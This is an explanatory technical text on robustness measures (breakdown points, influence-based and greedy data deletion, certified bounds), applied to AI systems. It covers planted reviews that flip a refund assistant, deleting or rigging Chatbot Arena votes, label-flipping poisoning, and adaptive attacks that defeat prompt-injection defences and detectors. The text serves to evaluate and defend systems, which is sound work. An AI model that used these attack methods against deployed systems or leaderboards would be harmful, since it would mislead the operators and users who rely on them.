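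One bad observation can move the mean by any amount, so its finite-sample breakdown point is $1/n$, which tends to zero as the sample grows. For the median it is $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$, or 5/10 for the sleep data. Loh instead uses the largest fraction of bad observations that still leaves the estimate bounded, which gives 0 for the mean and 4/10 for the median. Published figures can therefore differ by one observation depending on the definition, which matters a good deal when the whole sample is five retrieved passages.

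Hampel called the breakdown point "a weak and simple, but important global measure". It is weak because it only reflects whether bad values can move an estimate without limit. Four bad values among the ten patients can raise the median from 1.30 to 3.50 hours, enough to mislead a doctor, but this does not count as breakdown.

### The maximum bias curve

The *maximum bias curve* covers everything between a tiny share of bad data and the breakdown point. It gives the largest possible shift for each share $\varepsilon$:

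$$B(\varepsilon) = \sup_H \bigl|T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon H\bigr) - T(F)\bigr|$$

For the mean, it is infinite at every share above zero. For the median of standard normal data, the worst attack puts all the bad data on one side, say far to the right. Everything below the new median $b$ is then good data, and it must make up half of the total. With $\Phi$ for the normal distribution function, this means that $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b) = 1/2$, so

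$$B(\varepsilon) = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

Loh shows that this is the best achievable worst case for any estimator whose estimate shifts by the same constant when someone adds a constant to every data point.

The gross-error sensitivity gives a straight-line forecast of the same quantity, $B(\varepsilon) \approx 1.253\,\varepsilon$.

| Share of bad data | True maximum shift | Straight-line forecast |
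|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 |
| 20% | 0.319 | 0.251 |
| 30% | 0.566 | 0.376 |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 |
| 45% | 1.335 | 0.564 |
| 50% | No limit | 0.627 |

With 10% bad data, the straight-line forecast is about a tenth too low. At 40% it is about half the true figure, and at 50% it is still finite even though the bad data can move the median arbitrarily far. Loh reproduces a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and colleagues that the straight-line forecast is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are 12.5% and 25% bad data.

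The error is more serious when a decision depends on the estimate. Suppose a system acts when the median exceeds 0.5. An attacker needs 27.7% of the data to trigger the action, but the straight line gives 39.9%. A defender who relied on the local measure would overestimate the share of data the attacker needs by 44%. The local measure can also overstate the attacker's influence. A score that rises steeply and then levels off, such as $1 - e^{-5x}$ from the discussion of gradients, moves much less than its initial slope suggests.

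These figures assume an attacker who adds bad data to a random sample of good data. An attacker who can choose which good observations to replace moves the median further, because replacing a low value with a high one both removes a value below the median and adds one above it. The new median $b$ then satisfies $\Phi(b) - \varepsilon = 1/2$. When 10% of the data is bad, the shift is 0.253 instead of 0.140, so replacing data can move the median nearly twice as far as adding it.

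Limits on the values an attacker can submit can reverse the ranking of the two estimators. Suppose the attacker can submit only values between −1 and 1, perhaps because a form has a fixed scale. The largest influence on the mean is then 1, below the median's 1.253. An attacker who controls 40% of the data can move the mean by 0.4 and the median by 0.967. The usual advice to replace means with medians assumes that the attacker can submit extreme values. If the form rejects such values, following that advice can let the attacker move the result further.

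### From estimates to decisions

Suppose a clinic will switch its patients to the better sleeping drug if the estimated gain is at least one hour. Both the mean and the median favour switching. An attacker who wants to prevent the switch can replace some of the ten observations with any values. One replacement is enough if the clinic uses the mean. The lowest median the attacker can reach is as follows.

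| Observations replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible median (hours) | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | No limit |

The median's minimum flip budget is three, although breaking the median down takes five replacements. With a threshold of 1.2 hours, two would have been enough. The budget also depends on the reach. If the clinic rejects entries below zero, changing one observation is no longer enough to flip a decision based on the mean. Changing 4.6 to 0 lowers the mean only to 1.12, so the attacker also has to change 2.4 to 0, which lowers it to 0.88. The median still takes three replacements, so its advantage over the mean shrinks from two observations to one.

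Scores for single observations don't reveal any of this. Leaving out any one of the ten patients leaves the median at 1.30, so every leave-one-out score is zero. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, describes a companion tool, the sensitivity curve, which records the effect of adding one new observation at each possible value. It is also zero everywhere, because the two middle values are both 1.3 and the median stays there whatever value an eleventh patient has. The literature on worst-case data dropping addresses the separate problem of searching for groups of observations that matter together.

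**Bounded scores.** The breakdown point needs a different test of failure before it can apply to the refund assistant. The assistant's score is a probability, so it can't move without limit, and the strict definition would give even the most easily manipulated assistant the best possible breakdown point. Davies and Gather show that such a result means little, using an ordinary least-squares slope cut off at $n$ and $-n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The slope can't become infinite, so its breakdown point is 1, but in a sample of 1,000 an attacker can still push it as far as 1,000.

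The probability could be converted to log-odds, which are unbounded, but equal distances on that scale can have very different consequences. Moving from 0.5 to 0.999 covers about the same distance as moving from 0.999 to 0.999999, and only the first is likely to affect a decision. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) discusses a similar case, a time series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus noise. A distance that treats a fraction of 1 as infinitely far away puts fractions of 0.95 and 0.9999 far apart, although 100 observations would hardly distinguish them.

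The simplest solution is to measure whether the decision changes instead of how far the score moves. In the finite-sample definition, "the decision differs" replaces "the estimate has no limit", and the smallest $k$ becomes the minimum flip budget. Davies and Gather's *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups"* also uses a finite target, in an example where a player changes a sample one point at a time until, after ten moves, the median is at least 100. Davies and Gather warn in their original paper that replacing infinity with a large number destroys the simplicity of the breakdown point. They are right for a general-purpose estimate, where any such number would be arbitrary. A decision threshold is not arbitrary in the same way, because the shop has already set it and a customer gains nothing from moving the score past it.

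**Categories and votes.** The minimum flip budget also works when there is no score at all. Suppose the shop keeps eleven past cases on file, shows the model one case at a time alongside a new request, and takes the majority of the eleven answers. Eight answers say "refuse" and three say "refund", and a tie counts as a refusal. An attacker who can replace cases needs three, which turns 8–3 into 5–6. An attacker who can only add cases needs six. In general, if the leading answer is ahead by $g$ votes and keeps its lead in a tie, the budgets are

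$$\lfloor g/2 \rfloor + 1 \ \text{by replacing votes}, \qquad g + 1 \ \text{by adding them}.$$

An attacker must replace six votes to overturn a unanimous vote of eleven, but only one to overturn a 6–5 vote. Six is just over half, which matches the breakdown point of the median, but majority voting tolerates the replacement of almost half the votes only on the easiest requests, where the vote is unanimous. Averages of compass directions, which are also bounded, depend on agreement in the same way. According to Davies and Gather's *Addendum to the discussion of "Breakdown and groups"*, an estimate of direction can have a high breakdown point when the observations point roughly the same way, but only a low one when they are widely scattered.

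**Distances between texts.** Local-shift sensitivity is also hard to apply to language because it divides by the distance between two inputs, and there is no natural distance between two notes or help pages. Changing "30 days" to "90 days" alters one character and reverses the shop's policy, while a complete paraphrase alters nearly every character and may leave the policy unchanged. Counting edits and comparing embeddings would rank these changes differently. The choice of distance matters even for plain numbers. Davies and Gather cite the median absolute deviation, a common measure of spread, whose breakdown point is 1/4 under one standard distance between distributions and 1/2 under another. For text, it seems better to avoid distance and count what the attacker needs, such as passages, messages or attempts.

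The influence function also assumes that the attacker controls a tiny share of the data. That is reasonable for a training set, where one example may be among millions. But if an assistant reads only five passages, an attacker who controls just one controls 20% of its evidence. At 20%, the straight-line estimate understated the median's shift by a fifth.

Hampel, writing about regression and other structured problems, says that their breakdown behaviour deserves "more than a single number", and asks which outliers can cause which damage. For AI decisions, an analyst can find the minimum flip budget of each case in a test set and plot the share of cases that flip at or below each budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that assistant A withstands one or two planted reviews on all 100 late refund requests but flips on every request when there are three. Assistant B flips on 20 of the requests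 after a single review and withstands five reviews on the other 80. The median flip budget is three for A and more than five for B, which makes B look safer. But an attacker who can post only one review gets no refunds from A and 20 from B. The two curves cross between two and three reviews, which a single number for each assistant cannot show.

The analyst rarely knows the exact flip budget, but a successful attack gives an upper bound on it and a certificate gives a lower bound.

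### Objections to the breakdown point

Some statisticians regard the breakdown point as too pessimistic because it allows bad data to take any value. An estimator that can withstand 50% bad data is also often less precise as a result. Huber thinks that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is "just as foolish" as uncritically using a method with one below 5%. If gross errors make up 1% to 10% of routine data, as Hampel reports, protection against 45% looks excessive.

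That argument is sound for accidents, but error rates are a poor guide to attacks. Planted reviews might be 0.1% of the documents in the shop's store and still fill all five places in the prompt if their author writes them to match a common question. The relevant figure is their share of the documents that reach the decision. The objection does hold when a test gives the attacker too much reach. A test that lets the attacker rewrite the order record would produce an alarming flip budget for an attack that can't happen. The remedy is to describe the attacker correctly rather than to fall back on averages.

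The breakdown point can also vary from sample to sample. In an example from Davies and Gather, five of eleven values equal 1.3. The median absolute deviation is 0.2, but changing one other value to 1.3 makes it zero. A spread estimate of zero counts as a breakdown, so the breakdown point is 1/11, whereas for eleven distinct values it would be 5/11. This variation is a good reason not to quote one breakdown point for a method on all data. It matters much less for the minimum flip budget, which an analyst measures case by case.

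Davies and Gather's deepest objection concerns symmetry. Many textbooks present 1/2 as the highest possible breakdown point, on the grounds that nobody can tell good data from bad once the bad are in the majority. Davies and Gather trace the limit to a more specific assumption, equivariance, which for an average means that adding a constant to every observation adds the same constant to the estimate. Their example is the sample

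$$1.5,\ 1.8,\ 1.3,\ 1.5+\lambda,\ 1.8+\lambda,\ 1.3+\lambda$$

with $\lambda$ very large. Either half could be the original data and the other half a shifted copy. An equivariant estimate can't stay close to both halves, so for one of the two possible originals it must have moved a long way. Without equivariance the argument fails. An estimator that uses prior knowledge of the possible range can have a breakdown point of 1, and so can one that ignores the data and always returns zero.

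A refund decision has no such symmetry, because no operation on notes and records corresponds to adding a constant. So the ceiling of 1/2 doesn't apply, and neither does the protection equivariance gave against trivial solutions. An assistant that refuses every request is useless, but it has an infinite flip budget against customers who want refunds. Reports of flip budgets should therefore also include how often the system decides correctly when nobody is attacking it. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* recommends remembering "the spirit, not the letter" of any definition of breakdown, and reporting accuracy alongside the budget seems to be in that spirit.

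The lack of a ceiling can also help the defender. Davies and Gather point out that if the good data lie very close to a straight line, it may be possible to find the line even when the other 99% of the data are noise, because the good data have a feature that the noise lacks. In the refund case, that feature can be authorship. If the software records who wrote each passage and the shop's rule gives staff pages priority over customer reviews, one genuine page can outweigh any number of planted reviews. A majority vote that ignores authorship fails once the planted passages outnumber the genuine ones.

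## Finding the few data points that reverse a result

With ten sleep patients, an analyst can try every possible set of deletions, but this is impractical for larger datasets. There are about a billion ways to delete four of 400 observations, so trying them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, replace this search with a calculation that takes little more time than the original analysis. They wanted to check whether the conclusions of economic studies depend on a few people, but the same calculation also estimates how many records an attacker would have to delete to change a decision.

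### The method

Each of the $N$ data points has a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the point is in the analysis and 0 if not. The conclusion depends on a number $q(w)$, with its sign chosen so that an increase threatens the conclusion. For example, if the conclusion is that an effect is positive, $q$ is minus the estimated effect. The decision margin $\Delta$ is the increase in $q$ that would overturn the conclusion.

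1. Run the analysis on all the data, with every weight equal to 1.
2. Differentiate $q$ with respect to each weight. The result, $\psi_n = \partial q/\partial w_n$, is the influence score of point $n$. It equals the influence function at that point divided by $N$.
3. Sort the scores from the most negative to the most positive. Dropping a point with a negative score raises $q$.
4. Choose a share $\alpha$ of the data, such as 1%, and add up the most negative scores within that share. With $\psi_{(1)}$ for the most negative score, $\psi_{(2)}$ for the next, and so on, the predicted change is
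$$\hat\Psi_\alpha = -\sum_{n=1}^{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} \psi_{(n)},$$
leaving out any positive scores.
5. Drop those points and run the analysis again.

Broderick and colleagues call $\hat\Psi_\alpha$ the *approximate maximum influence perturbation*, or AMIP. To estimate a flip budget instead, the analyst goes down the sorted list until the sum passes $\Delta$, then counts the points included. The method works only if the estimate changes smoothly with the weights. Most regressions meet this condition, but the median does not, because it jumps from one observation to the next.

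The change measured in step 5 is a lower bound on the exact maximum, which is the largest change that any permitted set of deletions can cause. If the second analysis reverses the conclusion, that proves the conclusion is fragile, and the number of points dropped is an upper bound on the minimum flip budget for deletion. If the conclusion survives, the analyst has learned only that one set out of perhaps billions doesn't reverse it.

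A search can miss a reversal that exists, as the sleep data show. The clinic switches drugs if the mean gain is at least one hour, and the mean is 1.58. Only three patients are above the mean, with gains of 4.6, 2.4 and 1.8 hours. Based on their scores, dropping all three would lower the mean to 1.17, so no set of deletions should bring it below one hour. Actually dropping them lowers the mean to exactly 1.00, and dropping a fourth patient, with a gain of 1.4 hours, lowers it to 0.93 and reverses the decision. The prediction is wrong because it keeps each patient's weight at a tenth and the mean at 1.58, even after patients are removed.

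Four patients out of ten is a much larger share than the method is meant for. Broderick and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the approximation becomes accurate as the share of data dropped gets smaller. In a simulated regression, it was very good when that share was below 2.5%.

### Signal, noise and shape

A short derivation shows which results are fragile. Define the *noise* as the typical size of the influence scores, scaled up by $N$:

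$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (N\psi_n)^2}$$

This is the quantity that enters an ordinary standard error, which is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. Dividing the scaled scores by the noise gives $z_n = N\psi_n/\hat\sigma$, which have a mean of zero and a mean square of one. The predicted change then splits into two factors:

$$\hat\Psi_\alpha = \hat\sigma\,\mathcal{T}_\alpha, \qquad \mathcal{T}_\alpha = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{\lfloor \alpha N \rfloor} z_{(n)}$$

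The *shape* term $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ depends on the share dropped and on the tail of the scores, but not on their scale. Broderick and colleagues call the margin $\Delta$ the *signal*. The method predicts a reversal when $\Delta \le \hat\sigma\,\mathcal{T}_\alpha$, or

$$\frac{\Delta}{\hat\sigma} \le \mathcal{T}_\alpha.$$

This rule does not include the sample size, but the t-statistic does. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers use it to judge whether an effect could be due to chance. For a conclusion about the sign of an effect, it equals $\sqrt{N}\,\Delta/\hat\sigma$. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.025 and the scores follow a normal distribution, for which the shape term at 1% is 0.0266.

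| | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal divided by noise | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| t-statistic | 2.5 | 25 |
| Shape term for dropping 1% | 0.0266 | 0.0266 |
| Fragile at 1%? | Yes | Yes |
| Points to drop for a reversal | About 93 | About 9,300 |

A t-statistic of 25 all but rules out chance, yet deleting 0.93% of the data still reverses the result. A standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between random samples, which shrinks as the sample grows. Deleting the 1% of records that most support the result is not random, and its effect doesn't shrink with sample size. Extra data can still protect against an attacker who can delete only a fixed number of records. Someone who can delete 100 records can reverse the result of the smaller study but not that of the larger one.

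The shape term is at most $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$, which is 0.0995 at 1%, and reaches that limit when all the dropped points have the same score. A reader can therefore roughly check a published result using only its t-statistic and sample size. If $t/\sqrt{N}$ is above 0.0995, the method predicts no reversal at 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores. If it is below 0.0266 and the scores are roughly normal, the method predicts a reversal.

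Under this rule, deleting the best evidence for a conclusion reverses it only when the signal is small relative to the noise, so the test is less unfair than it may seem. In a trial with two equal groups and normally distributed outcomes, the noise is twice the standard deviation of the outcome, so a ratio of 0.0266 corresponds to an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. Most researchers would call that small. Some of the results that Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

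A study in Oregon found that Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, improved seven measures of health, most of them with p-values well below 0.01. For most of the seven, deleting around 0.5% of the participants reversed the sign of the effect. For one measure, deleting ten people removed the statistical significance. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, found the same problem in biology. In a comparison of gut cells from healthy and sick people, hundreds of results about individual genes changed when a single cell out of more than 1,000 was removed.

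The most extreme case that Broderick and colleagues report is a trial of microcredit, or small loans, with about 16,500 households in Mexico. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. The method predicted that removing one household would raise the estimate by 4.95, and rerunning the analysis without that household gave +0.4.

The original estimate was already statistically indistinguishable from zero, so that reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. The change in the standard error is more revealing, as it fell from 5.88 to 3.19 without the household. The squared standard error is the sum of the squared influence scores, and this one household contributed $4.95^2/5.88^2$, or 71%, of it. Removing 15 households turned the estimate into a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, which is a much more serious problem for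 anyone relying on the study.

### Deletion and gross error

Gross-error sensitivity measures the effect of an attacker who can add any value, while AMIP measures the effect of one who can only remove existing values. A result can be fragile by either measure and robust by the other. One false entry can reverse the clinic's decision based on the mean, but an attacker limited to deletion has to remove four patients. Ordinary least-squares regression has infinite gross-error sensitivity, yet it can withstand the deletion of 1% of the data if the signal is strong. Perfectly normal data with no outliers can be fragile if the signal is weak.

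Removing outliers therefore doesn't guarantee that a result will survive the deletion of a few more data points. In a study of cash payments to poor households in Mexico, the researchers had discarded the largest consumption figures, all from households that were not poor. Broderick and colleagues still found the results for those households much more sensitive to deletion than the results for the poor ones. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* that outliers are not the same as the points that drive a conclusion. Removing an outlier that works against the conclusion strengthens it.

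An attacker can usually delete only some of the records. On the clothes shop's website, for instance, customers can delete their own reviews and might get a few others removed by reporting them to a moderator. The analyst can easily account for this by sorting only the scores of the points the attacker could get removed. The 0.0266 figure then no longer applies, because it assumes the attacker can remove any point in the tail.

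### Masking

Adding up individual scores fails when points hide one another's effects, which statisticians call masking. Suppose an analyst fits a line through the origin to 100 points at (1, −1) and two points at (100, 100). The slope is the sum of $xy$ divided by the sum of $x^2$:

$$\frac{20{,}000 - 100}{20{,}000 + 100} = 0.990$$

Removing only one of the two distant points leaves the slope at 0.980, because the other point keeps it nearly unchanged. Removing both changes the slope to −1. The individual effects add up to 0.02, but the joint effect is 1.99, about a hundred times as large. The two help pages with the same returns window hid each other's effects in the same way.

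In this example the analyst would still find the problem by running step 5. The two distant points have the highest scores, and dropping them reverses the slope even though the method predicts almost no change. Refitting is therefore worthwhile even when the predicted change is too small to matter.

But refitting doesn't help if the method picks the wrong points. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) combined 1,000 points that slope downwards with a distant cluster of ten. The slope was 0.52 with the cluster and −0.99 without it. They used influence scores to look for the ten points whose removal would lower the slope most, but the ten selected came from both groups, and removing them left the slope positive. Adding up exact leave-one-out effects failed too.

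Influence scores can miss even a single point that reverses a result. In another test, Huang, Burt and colleagues placed one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) and 1,000 others near zero with a downward slope. The distant point pulls the fitted line almost exactly through itself, so its residual, the vertical distance from the line, is close to zero. Its influence score is proportional to the residual, so it is also close to zero. Yet deleting the point changes the slope from about 1 to about −1. This example contradicts Broderick and colleagues' argument that if a small set could reverse a result, the approximation would find it.

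The usual remedy is **greedy removal**, which deletes one point at a time. The analyst calculates the exact effect of deleting each point, deletes the one with the largest effect, then recalculates the effects for the remaining points and repeats. Once the first of two distant points is deleted, it no longer masks the effect of the second. This also works for the sleep data. After three deletions the mean is 1.00, so the patient with 1.4 hours is now above it and is deleted next.

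This was the only method that passed every test in the comparison by Huang, Burt and colleagues. In a dataset of 65,539 mouse brain cells, it found 172 cells whose removal reversed the relationship between two genes. The additive methods failed to reverse it even though they were allowed to remove 656 cells. In a dataset of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, it found three sales whose removal reversed the apparent effect of a swimming pool on the price, and the additive methods again failed. It took 76 seconds on a simulated dataset with 75,000 points and 50 explanatory variables, against 0.03 seconds for AMIP. A minute or so is acceptable for an ordinary regression, but the method could take far longer on a large AI model, where each deletion could mean training the model again.

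Huang, Burt and colleagues deliberately limited their tests to arrangements of data that could arise naturally and in which removing at most 1% of the points was enough to reverse the result. Greedy removal can do badly outside those limits. Moitra and Rohatgi studied how zoning for large plots related to house prices in 506 districts of Greater Boston, accounting for crime rates. Greedy removal deleted 90% of the districts before the effect disappeared, but their own algorithm needed to delete only the 27% that had any such zoning. Removing a few of these districts changes little until all of them are gone and there is nothing left from which to estimate the effect. An attacker who can plant data could create such a pattern on purpose, so passing a greedy test is weaker evidence of security than it is of scientific reliability.

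### Proving that no small set exists

Researchers have nevertheless reported failed searches as proof of robustness, treating an upper bound on the flip budget as a lower bound. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) re-examined two studies that did this. The first, on imprisonment in the American South, used the software of Broderick and colleagues and reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%. The second, on economic growth figures published by dictatorships, reported 5%, and they found a set of about 3%.

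A true lower bound certifies that no smaller deletion can work, but it is hard to compute. Moitra and Rohatgi prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that any exact method's running time must grow roughly as $N$ raised to a power proportional to the number of explanatory variables. Their algorithms give upper and lower bounds, but only for regressions with two or three variables. For 116 of 156 such regressions on the Boston data, the two bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Freund and Hopkins used standard optimisation software to find the exact minimum for seven microcredit trials, including the Mexican one. These are easy cases because each only compares households that were offered loans with those that were not. For the studies of imprisonment and dictatorships, they found no useful lower bound.

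Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, produced the first useful certificates for regressions with many variables. They split the effect of deleting a set of data points into the sum of its influence scores, which is easy to maximise, and an error term, for which they calculate an upper limit. The bound holds for any data, although it may be loose. The gap between the upper and lower bounds varies across their 14 regressions.

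| Regression | Observations | Deletions found by influence scores | Deletions found by greedy removal | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures and dictatorship | 3,895 | 136 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash payments, non-poor households, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash payments, poor households, period 10 | 10,368 | 570 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid, days not impaired by poor health | 21,881 | 72 | 72 | 21 |

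For the non-poor households, the lower and upper bounds are equal, so the minimum flip budget is exactly five. For the growth figures, it is between 29 and 110, or 0.7% to 2.8% of the data. The study's claim of 5% was therefore too high, though the exact error is unknown. In the Medicaid result, both search methods stopped at 72, but the true minimum could still be 21, so agreement between two searches is weak evidence that they have found the minimum.

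### AI leaderboards

The same method applies to rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

The ranking comes from the scores that best fit the votes. Fitting them is a form of logistic regression, so an analyst can differentiate the gap between two models' scores with respect to each vote's weight.

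Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to a historical dataset of 57,477 votes in which two versions of GPT-4 ranked first and second. Deleting two votes, or 0.0035% of the total, made them swap places. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large influence because a vote affects the scores more when its result is further from the expected one. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a comparison, losing it moves the model's score about 19 times as far as winning it.

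MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much less sensitive. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that the better questions and judges explain the difference. That is plausible, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the result depends heavily on how close the top two are. The figures for Chatbot Arena and MT-bench are both upper bounds, because the search used influence scores and may have missed a smaller set. The minimum for Chatbot Arena can only be one or two votes, but the minimum for MT-bench could be well below 92.

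Random deletion had far less effect. Huang, Shen and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials. The top model kept its place in 77 of them. On every other leaderboard they tested, including MT-bench, the top model kept its place in all 100 trials.

The two-vote result shows that the data could not separate the top two models, but we can infer little from it about the ranking as a whole. Nothing suggests that a few deletions could put the 45th model first. Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place if the confidence intervals of their scores overlap. Changing which models were in first place in that ranking took 29 deletions, which is a clear improvement on two but still only 0.05% of the votes.

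### Deleted votes and injected votes

An outsider who wants to manipulate a leaderboard usually can't delete other people's votes but can add new ones, much as someone who poisons an AI model's training data usually adds examples. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this in an idealised setting where the attacker knows which models are answering. With 20,000 new votes, voting only in comparisons that included the target model raised it by about four places on average. Strategies that also used comparisons between other models raised it by about ten, because the site estimates all the scores together and a rival's loss to another model therefore helps the target.

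The real site hides the models' names until the user has voted. This may do little to stop an attacker, since a team led by Yangsibo Huang showed in 2025 that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer. The attacker may also need far fewer votes to change positions near the top of the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues report that in some simulations by Min and colleagues, adding a few hundred votes to about 1.7 million changed the ranking significantly.

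Deletion isn't necessarily the more powerful attack just because it took two votes while injection took a few hundred. The experiments used different datasets and had different goals, and even on the same data the two budgets measure different things. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by the share of comparisons they win. In this invented example, model A has won 98 of 100 and model B has won 970 of 1,000, so A leads by 98% to 97%.

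| What the attacker can do | Votes needed to put B first |
|---|---|
| Delete any votes | 11 (all of them losses for B) |
| Add wins for B | 501 |
| Add losses for A | 2 |

Deletion is 45 times as efficient as adding wins for B, but adding losses for A is more efficient than either. Each new loss moves A's average a lot because A has few votes, while a new win for B joins a thousand others and barely changes its average. No general formula converts the number of votes needed for one method into the number needed for another, because each depends on how many votes a model has and how they are distributed. Someone searching for votes to delete also knows every result in advance, whereas someone casting new votes has to work with whichever pairs of models the site offers.

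The deletion budget matters most for people who can remove votes, such as the site's operator, who decides which votes count as spam. If removing two votes changes the winner, an ordinary choice of spam filter can change it too. Yangsibo Huang's team recommends identity checks, limits on how often a user can vote, and software to detect malicious votes. The first two make it harder to inject votes but don't change the deletion budget, which depends only on votes the site has already recorded.

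## Bounding the worst case with attacks and certificates

For one of the Medicaid results, all that anyone knows is that the smallest reversing deletion lies between 21 and 72 participants. Analysts of AI systems are usually in the same position, so they approach the minimum flip budget $b^*$ from both sides:

$$b_{\text{cert}} < b^* \le b_{\text{att}}$$

Here $b_{\text{cert}}$ is the largest budget that a certificate covers, and $b_{\text{att}}$ is the smallest budget with which an attack has succeeded. For leverage the roles are reversed, so an attack gives a lower bound equal to the change it caused, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If a tester finds a note that raises the late jacket's score from 0.10 to 0.60, leverage through the note is at least 0.50, and later tests cannot lower that bound.

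Even for simple models, the worst case may have to be bounded because computing it exactly can be too slow. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who changes the labels of training examples to alter a linear classifier's answer on one chosen case, such as the attacker's own loan application. They prove that finding the smallest number of label changes needed is NP-complete, so no known method is both exact and fast on large datasets.

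They therefore calculate two bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part and add up the results. Any classifier that gives the attacker's answer must contradict at least that many labels in each part, so the true minimum for the whole dataset can't be smaller than the sum. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the chosen case with the attacker's answer, train a classifier on the enlarged dataset and count how many of the original labels it contradicts. If the attacker changed those labels, this classifier would fit the data perfectly.

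| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Chosen cases that changed after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.79 | 17% |
| Letters | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.16 | 55% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548.16 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542.06 | 33% |

For the loans and the census data, the upper bound is about 30 times the lower one. These bounds are averages, and individual cases differ widely. In the census data, the lower bound is zero for more than half of the cases but above 500 for 5% of them, so the method can give a strong guarantee for some people and none for most.

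The last column shows a weakness in the upper bound. Gupta and colleagues check whether some linear classifier fits the changed labels and gives the attacker's answer, but training may produce a different classifier. When they retrained on the changed census labels, only 33% of the chosen cases got the attacker's answer. For the rest, they had not shown that the attack works against that training procedure.

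### Choosing a search

A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist. The simplest search tries random changes and keeps the best. Greedy search, which did best at finding data points to delete, can overlook changes that only work together. Gradient-guided search uses the model's derivatives to pick promising changes, which requires access to the model's internals. It works very well on images but less well on text, because it has to turn small shifts in the embeddings back into real tokens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used version that needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a 20-token string. They consider current methods of this kind unreliable for language models.

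A search is *adaptive* if the tester redesigns it around the defence in place. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive searches on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, usually using a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search. In the new attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's reactions and used the best texts to propose the next ones.

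Adaptive search raised the attack success rate above 90% for most of the defences. Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's standard attacks, but adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks, and the most resistant of these still failed 71% of the time.

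In one of the tests, keeping the defence's design secret would have stopped only a small share of the attacks. The defence, called MELON, runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the design and 95% of the time with full information.

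People did even better than automated search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. However, this compares the combined results of hundreds of people with those of one program. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose its texts, and a newer model might do better.

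These results prove that leverage was high, but they give little idea of the flip budget. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing power and gave the search each detector's confidence score, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. The old figures came from fixed attacks and the new ones from repeated tries on each case, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better search and how much from more attempts.

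### Attempts as a budget

A note that works one time in twenty has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty attempts. Applying the same calculation to the average success rate across a test set can give the wrong answer, because some cases are easier to attack than others. If the note never works on half of the cases and works one time in ten on the other half, the average is still one in twenty, but twenty attempts produce at least one success in only 44% of cases.

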